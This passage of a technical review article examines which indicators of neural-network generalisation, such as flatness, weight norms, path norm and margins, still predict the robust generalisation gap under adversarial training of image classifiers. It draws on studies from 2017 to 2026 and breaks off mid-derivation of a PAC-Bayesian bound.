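# Which indicators of generalisation carry over from standard training to adversarial training

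## Adversarial training and the robust generalisation gap

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, to lower a loss on a set of labelled images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Generalisation is how well the trained network performs on images outside the training set. Researchers have long looked for quantities, computed from a trained network and its training data, that predict generalisation. Most of this work studied networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether its results still hold when a network must also withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs.

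### Adversarial examples and training against them

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes adversarial examples as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural data but that a network gets wrong. One network in the paper classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack on the pixels.

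Researchers define in advance which alterations count as "slight". The most common rule allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, independently of the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is normally 8/255, so a colour value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 112 to 128. Such a change is hard to see, but an attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once.

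Standard training minimises the clean loss, which is the average loss on the images as they are:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $w$ its weights, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss on one image. Adversarial training minimises the robust loss instead, in which each image counts at its worst allowed alteration $\delta$:

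$$L_{\text{rob}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;w),\,y_i\big)$$

The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ means the largest change to any single pixel value. Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the maximum loss over all allowed alterations $\delta$, which is called a min-max objective. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program searches for alterations that raise the loss under the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies that step when the functions are smooth and the maxima are exact. Neither condition holds for a modern network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the robust training loss still fell steadily.

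The search for the harmful alteration is where projected gradient descent, PGD, comes in. It starts from a random alteration within the limit. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Every value moves by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and any value that has gone past the limit comes back to it (the "projection"):

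$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta^{(t)};w),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Only the sign of the gradient matters, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the worst change would push every value as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss. For example, suppose the limit ε is 8 and the step size α is 2, on the 0–255 scale, and the random start has raised one pixel value by 5. While the gradient there is positive, the value goes to +7 and then to +9, which the projection cuts back to +8. If the gradient later turns negative, the value moves to +6. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps in training on CIFAR-10.

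PGD searches for the worst case but does not prove that it has found it. The robust loss or error it yields is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and a longer search can only tighten that bound. The main CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 work kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. However, in the same work, restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single images gave final losses that clustered closely, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search does not often miss a much worse perturbation.

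Two variants of adversarial training and one test also recur in this literature. The first variant, TRADES, was introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). It adds to the clean loss a penalty on how far an allowed alteration can shift the network's prediction. The second, MART, comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) and puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong even unaltered. The test, AutoAttack, was introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, and an image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The user has no settings to choose. *Adaptive Causal Alignment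 for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls AutoAttack the default benchmark for defences.

### The gap, and robust overfitting

Loss is what training minimises, but what most people want to know is how often the network fails. The robust error on a set of images $S$ is the share for which some allowed alteration produces a wrong answer:

$$E(w;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction on } x+\delta \text{ differs from } y\big]$$

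The bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so a single successful alteration is enough to count the image as an error. The robust generalisation gap is then the difference between test and training data:

$$g(w)=E(w;\text{test})-E(w;\text{train})$$

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) with ε = 8/255. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 10.7% of training images and 62.8% of test images, a gap of 52.1 points. Standard training on the same data produces a much smaller gap. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on unaltered images reached 95.2% test accuracy, so its ordinary generalisation gap cannot exceed 4.8 points.

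A network can have a small robust generalisation gap and still perform badly. In the 2017 experiments, some networks were too small for the task, and PGD training led them to predict the same class for every image. With ten equally common classes, such a network has a robust error of 90% on both training and test data, so its gap is zero. An indicator can therefore predict the gap well but robust accuracy poorly, or the reverse.

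Robust loss can also rise without a matching rise in robust error, because error only counts whether a prediction is wrong, while loss keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in its mistake. In the run that produced the ResNet-18 above, robust test loss rose to around 4, well above the cross-entropy of about 2.3 that comes from guessing evenly among ten classes. The network still classified more than a third of the test images correctly under attack.

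Much of the gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed a larger network on CIFAR-10 through 200 epochs of adversarial training. After 100 epochs they cut the learning rate, the size of the weight updates, to a tenth. Robust test error dropped at once to 43.2%, the best of the whole run. From there it rose to 51.4% by the end, even as the robust loss on the training data went on falling. They named this robust overfitting. (Their figures are lower than those for the ResNet-18 partly because the network was bigger and partly because they attacked it with ten steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.)

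The same network's error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best point to 13.4% at the end, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues had shown that robust error is exactly the sum of two parts: the share of images that the network gets wrong even when they are unaltered, and the share that it gets right until someone alters them. In this run the second share grew from 29.3% to 38.0%, which more than accounts for the loss of robustness.

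Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other image collections:

| Data (limit on the alteration) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers (8/255) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes (8/255) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, large photographs (4/255) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting also appeared under TRADES and with every type of learning-rate schedule tried. Wider networks reached lower robust test error but also overfitted.

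The most effective remedy was early stopping, an old technique that tests robustness on held-out images during training and keeps the weights from the point where it peaked. With 1,000 images held out of the CIFAR-10 training set, this gave a ResNet-18 a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best point chosen in hindsight. Penalties on large weights and two popular ways of distorting the training images did no better by themselves. Only extra unlabelled data, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on this. Early stopping also made several newer methods look less impressive, since plain PGD training with early stopping matched the published result for TRADES. For the ResNet-18 of the running example, early stopping lowers robust test error from 62.8% to 54.6%, which still leaves more than half of the test images vulnerable.

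### What an indicator is for

Rice and colleagues point out that robust overfitting does not show up on the training set, where robust loss keeps falling. An indicator is meant to detect the overfitting anyway, usually from the training data. It is a number computed from the trained network that should consistently rise, or consistently fall, as the robust generalisation gap grows.

A thousand held-out images are enough to measure the gap of one network. Indicators are useful because a quantity that tracks the gap across many networks is a clue to why some generalise and others do not. If the quantity also causes good generalisation, researchers could add it directly to the training objective. They developed several adversarial training methods this way, and they still present a smaller gap as an advantage of new ones, such as the 2026 method of Luo and colleagues.

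The largest comparison so far, by Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), sorts the candidates into five families:

- Weight norms measure how large the weights are, or how far training has carried them from their starting values.
- Margins measure how far the score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for a wrong one.
- Smoothness measures compare the network's output on a clean image with its output on an altered version of the same image.
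- Flatness measures record how little the loss rises when the weights, not the image, change slightly.
- Gradient norms give the size of the loss's gradient, with respect either to the input or to the weights.

Each family of indicators is expected to correlate with the generalisation gap in a particular direction. For instance, larger margins should go with smaller gaps, because a prediction with a wide margin should be harder to overturn. Larger weights let the network fit more complicated functions, so they should go with larger gaps.

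To score an indicator, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute the indicator and the gap for each, and ask how well the two rankings agree. The usual yardstick is Kendall's τ. Three invented networks are enough to see how it works:

| Network | Robust generalisation gap | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 1.0 |
| B | 35 points | 3.0 |
| C | 50 points | 2.0 |

There are three pairs to compare. B has a larger gap than A and a higher indicator, so the two orderings agree. They agree for A and C as well. For B and C they disagree: C has the larger gap but the lower indicator. Two pairs out of three agree and one does not, so

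$$\tau=\frac{2-1}{3}\approx 0.33$$

τ would be 1 if the indicator's values for A, B and C were 1, 2 and 3, and −1 if they were 3, 2 and 1. Only the order matters, so the indicator need not rise linearly with the gap. When there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the indicator orders 70% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0 means that it orders half of them correctly, which is no better than chance. A strongly negative τ is as useful for prediction as a strongly positive one, because the ranking can be reversed, but it counts against a theory that predicted a positive τ.

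The score also depends on which networks are in the pool. Without B, the same indicator would score a perfect 1.

There are two ways to test whether an indicator that ranks standard networks correctly also ranks adversarially trained ones correctly. One is to compute it on unaltered images, as for standard networks, and see whether it predicts the robust gap. The other is to first replace clean images with altered ones and clean loss with robust loss, on the reasoning that an indicator should describe the loss that training minimised. Weight norms are the same in both versions because they do not depend on images. For the other families, the two versions are different quantities, and one may predict the robust gap even if the other does not.

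## What predicts generalisation in standard training

Until 2019, researchers who proposed an indicator usually tested it on a small set of networks, so nobody knew how the indicators compared. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and studied about 40 indicators. Flatness predicted generalisation best, and several weight norms predicted it worst. Later studies have confirmed that the worst of the norms fail, but have found flatness much less reliable than it first appeared.

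### Changing one setting at a time

For their main pool of convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings that affect generalisation: depth, width, learning rate, batch size (the number of images per training step), the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). They gave each setting three values and trained one network for every combination, for a total of 3⁷ = 2,187 networks.

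The researchers stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. For a similar reason, they left out data augmentation, which trains networks on randomly distorted copies of the images. Networks trained with augmentation generalise better but often cannot fit the training data as closely, so any indicator that reflects training loss would identify them without explaining why they generalise.

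Kendall's τ over the whole pool has a weakness, which is that an indicator can score well by detecting a single setting. Deeper networks in this pool had smaller gaps, so an indicator that captured depth and nothing else would get a τ of 0.362. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues compared networks that differ in one setting only. For the learning rate, they held the other six settings fixed, which leaves three networks, and computed τ among those three. They averaged the result over all combinations of the other six settings (729 in the full grid), did the same for every other setting, and took the mean:

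$$\Psi=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\text{average }\tau\text{ among networks that differ only in setting }i$$

The depth-only indicator has a Ψ of only 0.11. The table shows the scores of the main candidates, all of which should be positive according to theory.

| Indicator | τ over the whole pool | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
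| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The winning indicator is based on a search for the most harmful change to the weights, where each weight can move in proportion to its own size. It measures how large that change can get before training error passes 10%. A smaller limit means a sharper network.

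For comparison, the true gap with added random noise (standard deviation of two percentage points) had a Ψ of 0.487 and a τ of 0.714. Worst-case sharpness ranked networks about as well as this noisy gap when only one setting changed, but much worse over the whole pool.

In this pool, a larger product of the layers' spectral norms went with a smaller gap, whichever of the seven settings varied. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, so the product limits how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input. The relationship was strongest for depth, where ψ was −0.908. Theory suggests the opposite direction, because some proven bounds on the gap grow with this product. Greater distance from the starting weights also went with a smaller gap. One reason is dropout, which tends to shrink the gap but went with weights that had moved further.

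Jiang and colleagues did not treat a high Ψ as proof of causation, because a higher learning rate might both flatten a network and improve its generalisation, with no link between the two effects. They tried to rule this out with a conditional-independence test, which measures whether an indicator still carries information about the gap when up to two of the settings are known. Worst-case sharpness again ranked first.

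### Asking an indicator to hold everywhere

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should judge an indicator by its worst result, because an average can hide failures. An indicator that orders networks correctly in nine experiments out of ten and always gets the tenth backwards would have an excellent average. It would still be wrong somewhere as an explanation of generalisation, and the average wouldn't show where.

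They defined an environment as two combinations of settings that differ in one respect, such as three layers against four with everything else equal. For each combination they trained ten networks from different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs per environment. The sign-error SE is then, in essence, the share of pairs in which the indicator points to the wrong network as the one with the larger gap. It is 0 for an indicator that is always right, 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for an indicator that is always wrong. The score of an indicator $C$ is its highest sign-error in any environment $e$:

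$$\text{robust sign-error}(C)=\max_{e}\ \text{SE}(e,C)$$

They varied the learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), and discarded environments in which the two gaps differed by no more than chance. They made about 1.6 million comparisons across 24 indicators. Every indicator had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one environment it got the direction wrong every time.

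That is a severe standard, since one bad environment is enough to fail. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

- **Training-set size.** Most indicators correctly fell as the training set grew. Some norm-based bounds rose instead, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many indicators failed in most environments. A few based on average-case flatness did better. One of them worked well for the step from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.
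- **Width.** Every indicator had a worst case close to 1. Width barely changed the gap in the first place, and only 328 of 4,000 environments showed a difference larger than chance.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based indicators did better than the others.

On average, the path norm and the flatness measures did well and the spectral measures did badly, as in the 2019 study. Jiang and colleagues found indicators that predicted the effect of depth well, but in the CIFAR-10 networks of Dziugaite and colleagues, no indicator predicted it much better than chance, even on average. Dropout may be part of the reason, since two thirds of the settings in the 2019 grid included it and the 2020 networks had none. If so, a routine choice about how to train the networks can determine whether an indicator appears to work.

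Dziugaite and colleagues also gave an example of an indicator that predicts generalisation without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector that separates the training data by a set margin. The length of that vector gives a valid bound on the classifier's error. But multiplying the vector by ten after training changes its length without changing any predictions. The length predicts error only while the training rule stays in place, because it reflects how that rule and the data interacted.

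### Where flatter networks generalise worse

Both studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, turned to the larger models that people now use, above all transformers. They measured sharpness relative to the size of each weight, which makes it immune to rescalings that leave the predictions unchanged:

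$$S(w)=\max_{|\delta_i|\,\le\,\rho\,|w_i|}\ L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

Their main image experiments used ρ = 0.002, which lets each weight move by at most 0.2% of its size. They also computed sharpness after normalising the network's scores, because a network can lower its cross-entropy, and therefore its sharpness, just by scaling up all its scores.

They tried three pools of existing models:

- **Vision transformers on ImageNet.** The 56 models had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero with normalised scores. Without normalisation it was negative, so the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
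- **Fine-tuned CLIP models.** CLIP is an image model pre-trained on a far larger collection than ImageNet, and the pool held 72 versions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not reveal which of them did best on ordinary test images. On sketches, artistic renderings and other unusual pictures, flatter models did consistently worse.
- **Fine-tuned BERT models.** These 50 language models differed only in their random seed. On one set of trick sentences their errors ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

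A plausible explanation for the CLIP result is that high learning rates tend to produce flatter networks but don't always help generalisation. In training from scratch, a high learning rate often does help, so flatness and generalisation rise together. In fine-tuning, it overwrites features that the model learned from the larger collection, so flatter networks do worse on unusual images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to CIFAR-10 to test whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training had caused the failures. They trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 in one version and −0.36 in another. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68. These results conflict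 less with the high Ψ of 2019 than they appear to. Ψ compares networks that share every setting but one, and none of the 2019 networks used augmentation, so Ψ could not reflect the differences in augmentation that disrupt the correlation here.

They also showed in a toy model why no single version of sharpness can work for all data. The model is linear with a coefficient $\beta_i$ for each input, but it stores each coefficient as a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the weight changes, and under simplifying assumptions about the data, sharpness at a perfect fit has an exact form:

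$$\text{average-case}=\sum_i|\beta_i|,\qquad \text{worst-case}=\max_i|\beta_i|$$

Suppose one solution has coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Average-case sharpness is 1 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so the first counts as flatter. Worst-case sharpness is 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, which reverses the order. The average-case measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them matter about equally. Choosing between them therefore requires information about the data that the sharpness value does not contain.

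### Flatness and fragility in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added a mathematical counterexample, more evidence that the model pool matters, and a new flatness measure with mixed results.

The counterexample comes from *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025). Logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a network output $f$, it equals $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. Its curvature with respect to the output is 0.25 at an output of 0, about 0.0066 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. The loss is therefore almost flat for a very confident network, whose outputs are far from 0, and small changes to its weights barely affect the loss.

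Qiao and Wang turned this into a theorem. Take $n$ evenly spaced points on a line and give them any labels at all, even random ones. Some two-layer network fits every label with confidence $\gamma$, and the largest curvature of its training loss, $\lambda_{\max}$, satisfies

$$\lambda_{\max}\le O\big((n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}\big)$$

As $\gamma$ grows, the exponential dominates and the curvature goes to zero, so a network that has only memorised noise can be arbitrarily flat. This cannot happen with squared loss, because every network of this kind that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

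The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. It also covers only networks that take a single number as input. However, Qiao and Wang proved that flat solutions generalise well in the regions where predictions remain uncertain, provided that training has already found a solution that generalises at least weakly. Flatness alone does not guarantee good generalisation under the loss that most classifiers use.

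The amount of training data can also reverse the relationship. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured each network's flatness on the same small fraction. They measured flatness by how far they could move the weights in each of 500 random directions before the loss passed a threshold. On 1% of the MNIST handwritten digits, for example, the network trained on that 1% was the flattest and generalised worst, while the network trained on all 60,000 digits was much sharper and generalised far better. When they varied only the batch size, flatter networks had higher test accuracy.

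Other indicators have problems of their own. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many of them are fragile, meaning that small changes to training which hardly affect test error can change the indicator enormously. Their main example is the path norm, which multiplies the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output and adds up the products. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images, and repeated the whole series with three slightly different procedures:

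| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | stays near 0.1, with no steady direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls ten-thousandfold |

Test error was about the same in all three. An indicator that changes by a factor of a million while test error barely changes cannot rank networks across optimisers. There were already signs of this in the 2019 data, where the path norm's good overall score came largely from depth (ψ = 0.934) and its lowest ψ values were for the optimiser (0.153) and the learning rate (0.049).

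Zhang and Louis also tested an indicator based on average-case flatness, which many researchers regard as one of the most reliable. It was much steadier when they changed the optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the true errors on the three differ widely. One objection to their argument is that a good indicator should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which solution a network reaches. They accept this where the predictions change, and object only to large swings when predictions and test error stay the same.

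The most recent paper to defend flatness as an indicator of generalisation is *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026). It derives an exact formula for the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer of a convolutional network, scaled by the size of that layer's weights. The formula doesn't need the random sampling that other estimates do, and takes a fraction of a second to compute. On 84 ResNet-18s, pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 with various optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes, sharper networks had larger generalisation gaps. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.76, though it is usually somewhat higher than Kendall's τ on the same data.

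The correlation was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 but only 0.12 for VGG-16, which hardly supports Taleghani and colleagues' description of it as consistent across architectures. Their augmentation experiment repeats the pattern of 2023. Within each of four augmentation schemes, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.73. Between schemes, however, the order reverses. Networks trained without augmentation were the flattest on average (2.5, against 4.3 to 5.0 for the others) but had the largest gap. The formula also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to a class. This factor shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain, whether it is right or wrong, which is the loophole in Qiao and Wang's theorem.

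### Margins

In the 2019 comparison, margins predicted the generalisation gap only weakly. The inverse of the margin had a ψ of 0.758 for depth but −0.593 for dropout, and the two largely cancelled out.

Researchers also use "margin" for the input margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. A network with large input margins is by definition hard to fool with small alterations. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that the average input margin did not predict test accuracy for most of the eight groups in a public benchmark of 550 trained networks, although one might expect networks that are hard to fool to generalise well.

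Mouton and colleagues argue that the nearest decision boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. Brightening them may change a network's answer, but no test image will have bright border pixels. They therefore measured the distance only along the few directions in which the training images vary most, between three and eight depending on the dataset. This constrained margin generally predicted generalisation better than other margins and was highly competitive with the best indicators of any kind on the benchmark. In his doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), Mouton examined margins more widely and concluded that in many cases a large margin does not correlate strongly with performance on held-out data.

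### Where each family stands

| Indicator | Status for standard training | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness | Disputed | Best in 2019 and often good among similarly trained networks; weak or reversed across augmentation schemes and in fine-tuned models |
| Path norm | Disputed | Good on average in 2019 and 2020; changes up to a millionfold with the optimiser and learning rate |
| Spectral norms, distance from the starting weights | Rejected | Wrong sign in 2019; spectral norms poor again in 2020 |
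| Size of the weights | Rejected | τ of 0.07 in 2019 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | Supported by one study | τ of 0.31, positive for all seven settings |
| Margin | Weak | τ of 0.12 in 2019, with opposite signs for depth and dropout |
| Input margin, any direction | Rejected | No prediction for most groups in the 2023 benchmark |
| Input margin, main directions of the data | Supported on one benchmark | Better in general than other margins |

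## The case that most complexity measures fail under adversarial training

Many indicators are complexity measures, which quantify how complicated a function the network has learned. Lower complexity should go with a smaller generalisation gap. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested four of these measures on adversarially trained networks. On three of them, a network that had memorised pure noise could score as simpler than one that had learned to recognise images. Dong and colleagues concluded that complexity measures can hardly explain robust generalisation.

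### The random-label test

The test for complexity measures comes from standard training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that networks could still fit them. Because the labels have no connection with the images, the network must memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. It may have the same architecture, number of weights and training images as a network that generalises well, so none of these can explain the difference. A complexity measure that explains it must be higher for the random-label network.

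Dong and colleagues first tested whether adversarial training can memorise random labels. This is harder than in standard training because the network must give the same arbitrary label to every allowed alteration of an image. They trained a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and ten steps of PGD. On true labels, plain PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust training accuracy. On random labels, TRADES again reached almost 100%, but PGD training failed to converge. Larger networks, other optimisers and a weaker attack did not help. PGD training converged when they cut ε to 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

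Dong and colleagues found that PGD training failed to memorise the random labels because its gradients were unstable. The TRADES objective includes the clean loss, which dominates at first, so the network memorises the unaltered images before it deals with the altered ones. Under PGD training, the network has to do both at once, and the gradient changes abruptly when the weights move slightly. When the researchers started with the clean loss and shifted gradually to the robust loss, networks trained with PGD also memorised the random labels, so they had not lacked the capacity to do so.

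The robust generalisation gaps of twelve TRADES networks show how cleanly the labels divide them:

| Regularisation | Gap with true labels (points) | Gap with random labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 99.4 |
| Data augmentation | 51.7 | 85.9 |
| Weight decay | 60.6 | 99.3 |
| Dropout | 59.5 | 92.1 |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 48.1 | 69.4 |
| Weight decay and dropout | 57.6 | 81.4 |

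Every random-label network has a larger gap than every true-label network. No random-label network exceeded 0.24% robust accuracy on test images, far below the 10% that a network would get by giving the same answer every time. Regularisation reduces the gap but does not explain why the true-label networks generalise, because the true-label network trained without it still classified 37.5% of test images correctly under attack.

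### Three failures and a partial success

Dong and colleagues then plotted four measures against the robust generalisation gap for networks trained on true or random labels, with various combinations of regularisation. In the formulas below, $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $\gamma$ is a margin on the network's scores and $d$ is a random direction in weight space.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
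|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | $\frac{1}{\gamma}\prod_i \lVert W_i\rVert_2$ | Fails |
| ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute weights) | $\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert_1$ | Fails |
| Curvature of the loss with respect to the input | largest eigenvalue of $\nabla_x^2\,\ell$ | Fails |
| Flatness of the robust loss with respect to the weights | change from $L_{\text{rob}}(w)$ to $L_{\text{rob}}(w+d)$ | "More reliable" |

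The first three measures could all be lower for random-label networks than for true-label ones, although each had a good argument behind it. The product of spectral norms appears in proven bounds on both the robust gap and the standard one. Other researchers had penalised the ℓ1 norm to shrink the robust gap. Input curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the image changes, which seems close to what an attacker exploits. Dividing the two norms by the margin is meant to correct for networks that simply scale up their scores.

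The fourth measure is a form of average-case flatness, computed on the robust loss. Dong and colleagues call it "more reliable" than the others, so their paper is one source of the claim that flatness is the most reliable indicator of robust generalisation. But they showed only that one flatness measure did better than two norms and one curvature measure on a small set of networks, and they did not quantify the difference. They did not test the input-gradient norm or the margin by itself. They also made no exception for flatness when they concluded that complexity measures "cannot adequately explain and ensure" robust generalisation, which they left as an open problem.

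### Why theory predicts trouble

Robust learning can need more data than standard learning. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, describe a result from *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) on telling apart two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. A standard classifier needs a fixed number of examples however large $d$ is, but a robust one needs a number that grows like $\sqrt d$. Weight norms contain no information about how far an adversary may alter an input, so a norm that predicts the clean gap has no obvious way to predict the robust gap too.

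A linear classifier shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label $y$ of 1 or −1 from the sign of the total. The worst alteration uses the full ε on every pixel value, so the attacker's gain is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,\langle w,\,x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\,\langle w,x\rangle-\epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

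Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, the attack lowers the score by 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02.

To turn this into a bound on the gap, Yin and colleagues used Rademacher complexity, which amounts to a random-label test in mathematical form. Give each of the $n$ training images a random sign $\sigma_i$, find the classifier in the class whose scores agree with the signs best, and average over all assignments of signs:

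$$\mathfrak{R}=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

A class that can match any pattern of signs can memorise anything, and its training loss reveals little about its loss on new data. For linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most $W$, the results of Yin and colleagues give the following bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

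$$\text{robust test loss}\;\le\;\text{robust training loss}+2BK\Big(\mathfrak{R}+\epsilon W\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{n}}\Big)+3B\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss and $K$ limits how fast the loss changes with the score. The alteration limit $\epsilon$ appears in the term $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$, and setting it to zero recovers the standard bound. Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the robust complexity that matches the upper bound up to a constant, so a better proof could not remove this term.

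The factor $\sqrt d$ depends on how one measures the weights, and it disappears if $W$ limits the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of the weight vector. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi et al., 2020) shows, for any combination of norms, when the adversary adds a term that depends on the dimension.

This suggests penalising the ℓ1 norm during training. On the MNIST digits, Yin and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the robust gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network. The ℓ1 norm still failed the random-label test. The two findings are compatible because lowering a quantity within one training procedure can help even if that quantity does not rank networks from different procedures.

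### How much complexity the adversary adds

For deep networks, the earliest bounds grew much more than this. One by Farnia and colleagues (2018) contained an extra factor that increases with ε and the layers' spectral norms, and that goes to infinity as the loss's input gradient approaches zero anywhere close to the data. Such terms suggested that the robust gap might be large because an adversary greatly increases the complexity of the learning problem.

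Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, argued that those terms were artefacts of the proofs. They derived a bound without them. Leaving out logarithms, the margin and the network's dimensions, it is

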